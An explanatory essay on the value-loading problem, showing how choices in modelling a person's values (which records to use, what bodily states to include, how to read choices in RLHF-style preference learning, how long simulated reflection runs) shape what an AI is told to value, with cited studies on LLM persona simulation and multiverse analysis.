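*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a mathematician's 2023 blog post, argues that builders make ethical choices when they decide how to simplify a model of a person. It discusses Christiano's 2012 definition, in which a modelled person reflects for centuries and then tells an AI what to value. Any model of a brain leaves something out. Scientists usually judge a simplification by whether the model's predictions are still accurate, but nobody can check a prediction about centuries of reflection. Each simplification therefore amounts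 to a decision about what matters to ethical thinking, even if the builder made it for technical reasons.

### Which records to collect

A builder can record what people do or ask them what they want, and research on news feeds shows that the two can differ widely. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 readers stated with the topics they clicked on most. A reader's most-clicked topic was among the stated ones 77% of the time, but the full lists had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical lists. (Two lists of five topics with two in common overlap by 0.25, because they share two of eight distinct topics.) In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds based on young adults' stated preferences differed more from the feed that maximised engagement than a random feed did.

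People's clicks and their statements can both misrepresent what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) proves that the content people spend longest on can differ from the content that serves them best. It may leave them wanting more, or it may take longer to deliver less, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. People's statements, meanwhile, can be wishful.

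Suppose nearly all of the charity director's grants went to programmes within a day's drive, though she says in an interview that distance doesn't matter. A model fitted to the grants would reject a better programme abroad, while one fitted to the interview would approve it. She may have chosen local programmes because she could inspect them, or she may care more about her neighbours than she likes to admit. A builder who collects only one kind of record won't notice the conflict.

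### What to leave out of the person

The blog post's main example is hunger. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of a model that will reason about ethics. But we sympathise with hungry people partly because we can go hungry ourselves, so there is also a reason to include it. A builder might compromise by including hunger and letting the modelled person make decisions only after a meal.

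Suppose a model of the director has to divide money between famine relief and school books. If the model leaves out hunger, it may treat missed meals as just another statistic and favour the books. If it includes hunger, it may give much more to famine relief, either because it represents the stakes more accurately or just because the modelled director is hungry. The compromise keeps the sympathy but removes the urgency, so the builder has to judge which effects of hunger are insight and which are interference. The other two designs also depend on the builder's judgement about this. The author has the same worry about other parts of bodily life, since he thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch.

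Nobody has run this experiment on an emulation, but researchers have built simulated people from language models in several ways and compared the results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, began with 1,000 profiles per US state, based on census data such as age, sex and race. Language models then added facts such as income and occupation in one version, added political affiliation and leisure interests as well in another, and wrote a free-form description in a third. The more of a profile the language models had written, the further left the simulated voters moved, until every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 presidential election. Simulated people with detailed profiles were also more likely to prefer expensive green cars to cheap ones, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

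*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) reports a similar result with a different model. Census-based profiles predicted the winner in eight of nine states, and profiles with added objective details predicted it in only five. In California, 98.2% of the simulated voters chose the Democrat, compared with 58.7% of real ones.

A profile with an added income and occupation may look plausible on its own. These people were invented, so the errors showed up only in the totals. A builder who asks a language model to fill gaps in the director's record, or to write it up as a biography, could introduce the same kind of slant, with no election result to expose it.

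The choice of language model matters too. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) measured how many comments simulated users received per post. In a mixture of four language models, the persona explained 5.6% of the variation and the underlying model explained 31.7%. Most of the 31.7% came from one unusual model. In a mixture of two models, the persona explained 8.6% and the model 10.2%.

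A model also answers when the builder has left out something important. Suchecki and Florès withheld the attribute that most influenced a language model's answers to each survey question. For 13 of the 15 questions, the attribute that had ranked second became the most influential. A builder who left out the director's religion might therefore get a confident answer based on her politics.

### How to read a choice

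The builder next has to infer the person's values from their choices. Most methods assume that people choose what they value more, with some random slips (the Boltzmann assumption). The builder also has to assume what people are comparing when they choose.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two assumptions, using a simple game in which a van makes deliveries. People watch two short clips of the van and pick the one they prefer. The usual assumption is that they compare partial return, the total reward earned during each clip:

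partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The alternative is that they compare regret, which is how far the driving in each clip falls short of the best possible driving:

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V*(sₜ) is the highest total reward the van can still expect from its position at step t. Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the highest it can expect after making the move it actually made. A perfect move therefore adds nothing to the regret. If every move has a predictable result, the formula simplifies:

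regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

Both assumptions use the reward-model formula, which depends only on the difference between two scores. A clip's score is its partial return under the first assumption and its negated regret under the second.

Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. The van starts ten moves away, so the best possible total is 40.

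| Clip | Partial return | Best total from where it ends | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three moves towards the destination | −3 | 43 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |
| Three moves away from it, collecting two coins | −1 | 37 | 40 − (−1 + 37) = 4 |

If people compare partial return, 88% of them should prefer the coins, but if they compare regret, 98% should prefer the clip in which the van heads for its destination.

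Suppose a builder doesn't know the rewards and has to infer them from someone who keeps choosing the van that heads for its destination. If the builder assumes the person chooses by regret, the builder can conclude that the person wants the van to arrive. A builder who assumes the person chooses by partial return sees two three-move clips that differ only in the coins, and concludes that the person dislikes coins. On a new map, the rewards inferred from partial return would make the van steer around coins but wouldn't direct it to any destination.

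Another weakness of partial return is that, when all the clips are the same length, it can predict the same preferences for rewards that call for opposite behavior. Changing the reward for each move from −1 to +1 adds 6 points to every three-move clip, so the differences between clips stay the same. But a van that loses a point per move should hurry to its destination, while a van that gains one should avoid arriving for as long as possible.

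Knox and colleagues tested both assumptions on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had first learned what everything in the game was worth. The regret assumption gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing (geometric means, calculated from the reported losses). The difference is small, but when the researchers learned rewards from small sets of preferences, the regret assumption led to near-perfect driving more often. With large sets, both assumptions did well, but partial return did so only with comparisons that the researchers had collected specifically to improve its performance. Without those comparisons, it did worse than moving at random.

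Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to choose as the assumption predicts. They showed some participants the partial return or regret of each clip, trained others to work it out, and changed only the question for others. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret. The table gives the share of choices that each assumption predicted correctly, ignoring random slips.

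| Method | Partial return: control group | Partial return: influenced group | Regret: control group | Regret: influenced group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing the figures | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Each group had only nine or ten people, except for the first method, which had about 40. Still, most of these effects are large. The researchers had taught everyone the same rewards, so they were trying to change how people turned values into answers, not the values themselves. A builder who saw 75% agreement without knowing about the training might think that people naturally choose this way. The participants trained to use partial return didn't particularly believe in it. They rated their agreement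 with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, while those trained to use regret rated theirs at 6.3.

Better agreement didn't always lead to better rewards either. After people were trained to use partial return, assuming that they used it predicted their choices much better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to worse driving than the rewards learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to missing comparisons between clips that ended early and clips that didn't, which would have helped establish the penalty for a move.

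Builders also make assumptions about what a person could see and which options they had. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. A builder who assumes that the person's only mistakes are random would infer that the nearby reward is almost as good. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), someone buys peanuts at a supermarket, and what a builder should infer depends on what else the person could have bought. Similarly, if the rheumatologist prescribes a mediocre drug because her pharmacy stocks nothing better, a builder who thinks she could have prescribed anything will infer that she prefers mediocre drugs. In the most extreme case, a wrong assumption about the options can lead the builder to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

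Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, offer some reassurance. They show that small, specially constructed biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred values, but that under assumptions they consider reasonable:

error in values ≤ constant × error in the model of the person

Halving the error in the model of how people choose would then halve the upper limit on the error in the inferred values. This is a good reason to study human mistakes more closely, but it helps less when two builders disagree about what counts as a mistake. For example, they might disagree about whether the director's preference for local programmes is a bias or a loyalty.

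### What counts as a good fit

Suppose a builder tests two models of the rheumatologist on 1,000 routine patients and 20 emergencies. Model A matches her decisions on 950 routine patients and 10 emergencies, and Model B matches them on 930 and 18. A scores higher if every patient counts equally (94.1% to 92.9%), but B scores higher if the two kinds of patient count equally (91.5% to 72.5%). The choice between the models hardly matters for an ordinary week at the clinic, but it would matter a lot in an epidemic that made most of her patients emergencies.

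*Synthetic Personalities* found a conflict of this kind among real digital twins. It built twins of the same 500 German survey participants in 60 ways, varying the language model, the amount of information, its format and whether the twin reasoned before answering. The most accurate design had an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.502 between people's answers and their twins'. Another design had the highest correlation, 0.590, but an accuracy of 76.7%. The best design therefore depends on whether someone wants answers close to the real ones or wants to know how one person differs from another.

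Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, examined how much such choices can change a research finding. The study used 252 designs to simulate 85 real people's answers to two psychological questionnaires, one on the belief that people get what they deserve and the other on gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The designs differed in the language model, its settings, the demographic information and whether the questions were asked together or separately.

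Among the real people, the two scores had a correlation of 0.26. Among the simulated people, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the design. One design gave 0.24, but raising its temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, from 1 to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18. Designs that were better at ranking people on the first questionnaire tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the two scores.

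This comparison is less damning than it looks, because a sample of 85 is small. When Cummins split the real people into two random halves, the correlation in one half typically differed from that in the other by 0.24. The simulated samples were off by 0.26, so they were about as good a guide as another small group of people. But a larger test, with 500 people, also found big differences between designs. It repeated a well-known study that had reported a correlation of 0.72 between the patterns in simulated and real political survey data. Among the designs that produced usable results, the figure ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who tried only one could have concluded that simulation works well or that it barely works.

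### How long to reflect, and under what conditions

The blog post criticizes Christiano's definition for replacing the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the simulation. People have at least been thinking about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has strong intuitions about how long a simulation should run.

The author accepts that the modelled person's views might settle down eventually, in which case the exact length wouldn't matter much. Suppose each year of reflection takes the director a tenth of the remaining distance from her present view to a settled one, and she would accept the gamble on 1,000 people once she had gone 80% of the way. After n years, she has covered:

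share of the distance = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 65% after ten years and 99.5% after fifty. A builder who stops at ten years gets the answer that she would refuse, but any length of 16 years or more gives the answer that she would accept.

But whether she settles can depend on her surroundings. The author mentions an environment with regular "stress-test" events. Suppose a crisis every ten years sends the director back to her original view. She never gets past 65%, so she refuses the gamble however long the simulation runs. The builders could reasonably include crises, because a conclusion she abandons under pressure may not be worth much, or leave them out, because people often think badly in a crisis.

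### Can the modelled person choose instead?

Christiano replies that idealised people can choose whatever experiences they think would help, and this does take some decisions away from the builder. If nobody knows whether the rheumatologist should spend a year on a hospice ward before deciding about end-of-life care, the modelled rheumatologist can make that choice herself.

But she can choose only from what the builder has made possible. If her model leaves out hunger, she can't go hungry for a week to find out what it is like. She also makes her first choice in the condition the builder started her in, and a well-fed, comfortable person may see little need to suffer. The writer Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique, but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it himself. An idealised Hitchens in pleasant surroundings could easily have declined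 to try it and kept his old opinion.

Christiano accepts that idealisation can distort a person in other ways. For example, a selfish person's idealised version might look after itself instead of the real person.

Starting with the person exactly as they are today would be less arbitrary than most alternatives, but the builder still has to pick a day. The director might make different first choices the morning after a famine appeal than the morning after a fraud in one of her programmes.

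### When different designs agree

Perhaps the builder's choices matter less than they seem to, because most reasonable designs lead to the same answer. The blog post compares the right values to a beacon on a hill, which travellers notice from whichever smaller hill they have stopped on. Its author thinks this is possible but wouldn't bet the future on it. If it were true, many different designs should agree, and their agreement would be evidence for their shared answer.

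Some findings do hold when the design changes. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) simulated people with three language models, including versions of GPT and Claude. With all three, simulated clients accepted a revised contract letter more often when it changed both payment and liability than when it changed liability alone. The study separates agreement on an effect's direction from agreement on its size, which is sensible because a builder may have good evidence for only one of them.

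How much agreement is worth depends on whether the designs could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a builder thinks the director is equally likely to accept or refuse the gamble, and has five designs that are each right 80% of the time. All five predict that she would accept. If their errors are independent, the odds that she would accept are:

(0.8 / 0.2)⁵ = 1,024 to 1

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five share a flaw that makes them predict acceptance whatever she thinks. The odds become:

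(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 4 to 1

Adding more designs of the same kind lowers the odds. If ten agree, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. Ten independent designs would probably have disagreed at least once, so a shared flaw is the more likely explanation for their agreement.

Language models often share flaws. Li and colleagues had six models write profiles and then simulate voters from each other's profiles, and the bias appeared across the models. Both models that Suchecki and Florès tested relied too heavily on the profile. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all point the same way, but it can help when errors point in different directions. They seem to have done so in Cummins's first study, where the average correlation over all designs was 0.21, fairly close to the human figure of 0.26.

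A check on the director's model should therefore vary the assumptions most likely to change its answer. A hundred designs that use different language models but all leave out hunger may give the same answer about famine relief only because they share that omission.

### Making the choices visible

Cummins recommends that researchers state in advance what a simulated sample is for, which human data they will compare it with and what would count as success. Otherwise they can try many designs and report the one that gave the answer they expected. For a model of the director, the builder would also write down in advance how the model treats hunger, which of her choices count as mistakes and how long she reflects.

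The builder can then run every reasonable combination of choices and show how the answers vary. Social scientists call this a multiverse analysis, and they often plot the sorted results as a specification curve. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies it to an earlier study, using 960 combinations of choices. Listing the combinations by hand is tedious, and one researcher may miss some, so *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used AI agents to propose analyses of one dataset on immigration and welfare, and kept the 4,392 that passed a review for serious errors. Some choices consistently shifted the conclusion. The agents should also vary in their underlying model and the methodological outlook they are given, because *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) finds that both affect their conclusions.

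Cummins suggests that builders who also want to pick the best design choose it on one part of the human data and test it on the rest. With little data, the design that does best may just have been lucky. In the study of 85 people, the design that came closest on one half of the data estimated a correlation of 0.169 when the true figure was 0.165. On the other half, it estimated −0.02 when the true figure was 0.357. In the study of 500 people, the best design's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

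For the director's decision about the programme abroad, a builder might choose among two kinds of record, three treatments of hunger, three accounts of her mistakes, two measures of fit and four lengths of reflection, which makes 144 possible designs. Suppose 90 of them predict that she would fund the programme. That share, 62.5%, isn't the probability that she would, because the builder decided which designs to include and could change the figure by adding more of one kind. The split by record is more useful. Of the 72 designs based on her interview, 68 predict that she would fund the programme, compared with only 22 of the 72 based on her grants. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of record, which she can help with.

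She might explain that her trustees used to forbid grants abroad, which would be a good reason to discard the designs that treat her grants as free choices. She should be able to object in this way to any part of the model, including its list of her mistakes, and the builder should have to rerun the model or explain why not. Ideally, the builder would ask for her objections before showing her the verdicts, so that she can't reject designs just because she dislikes their answers. The order also matters because the delivery-game experiments showed that seeing a number can change what people choose.

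The director can say whether she wants the model to represent what hunger is like, and whether she would trust a version of herself that had never missed a meal. She can answer these questions even though she can't tell whether the model is right about what she would conclude after a thousand years.
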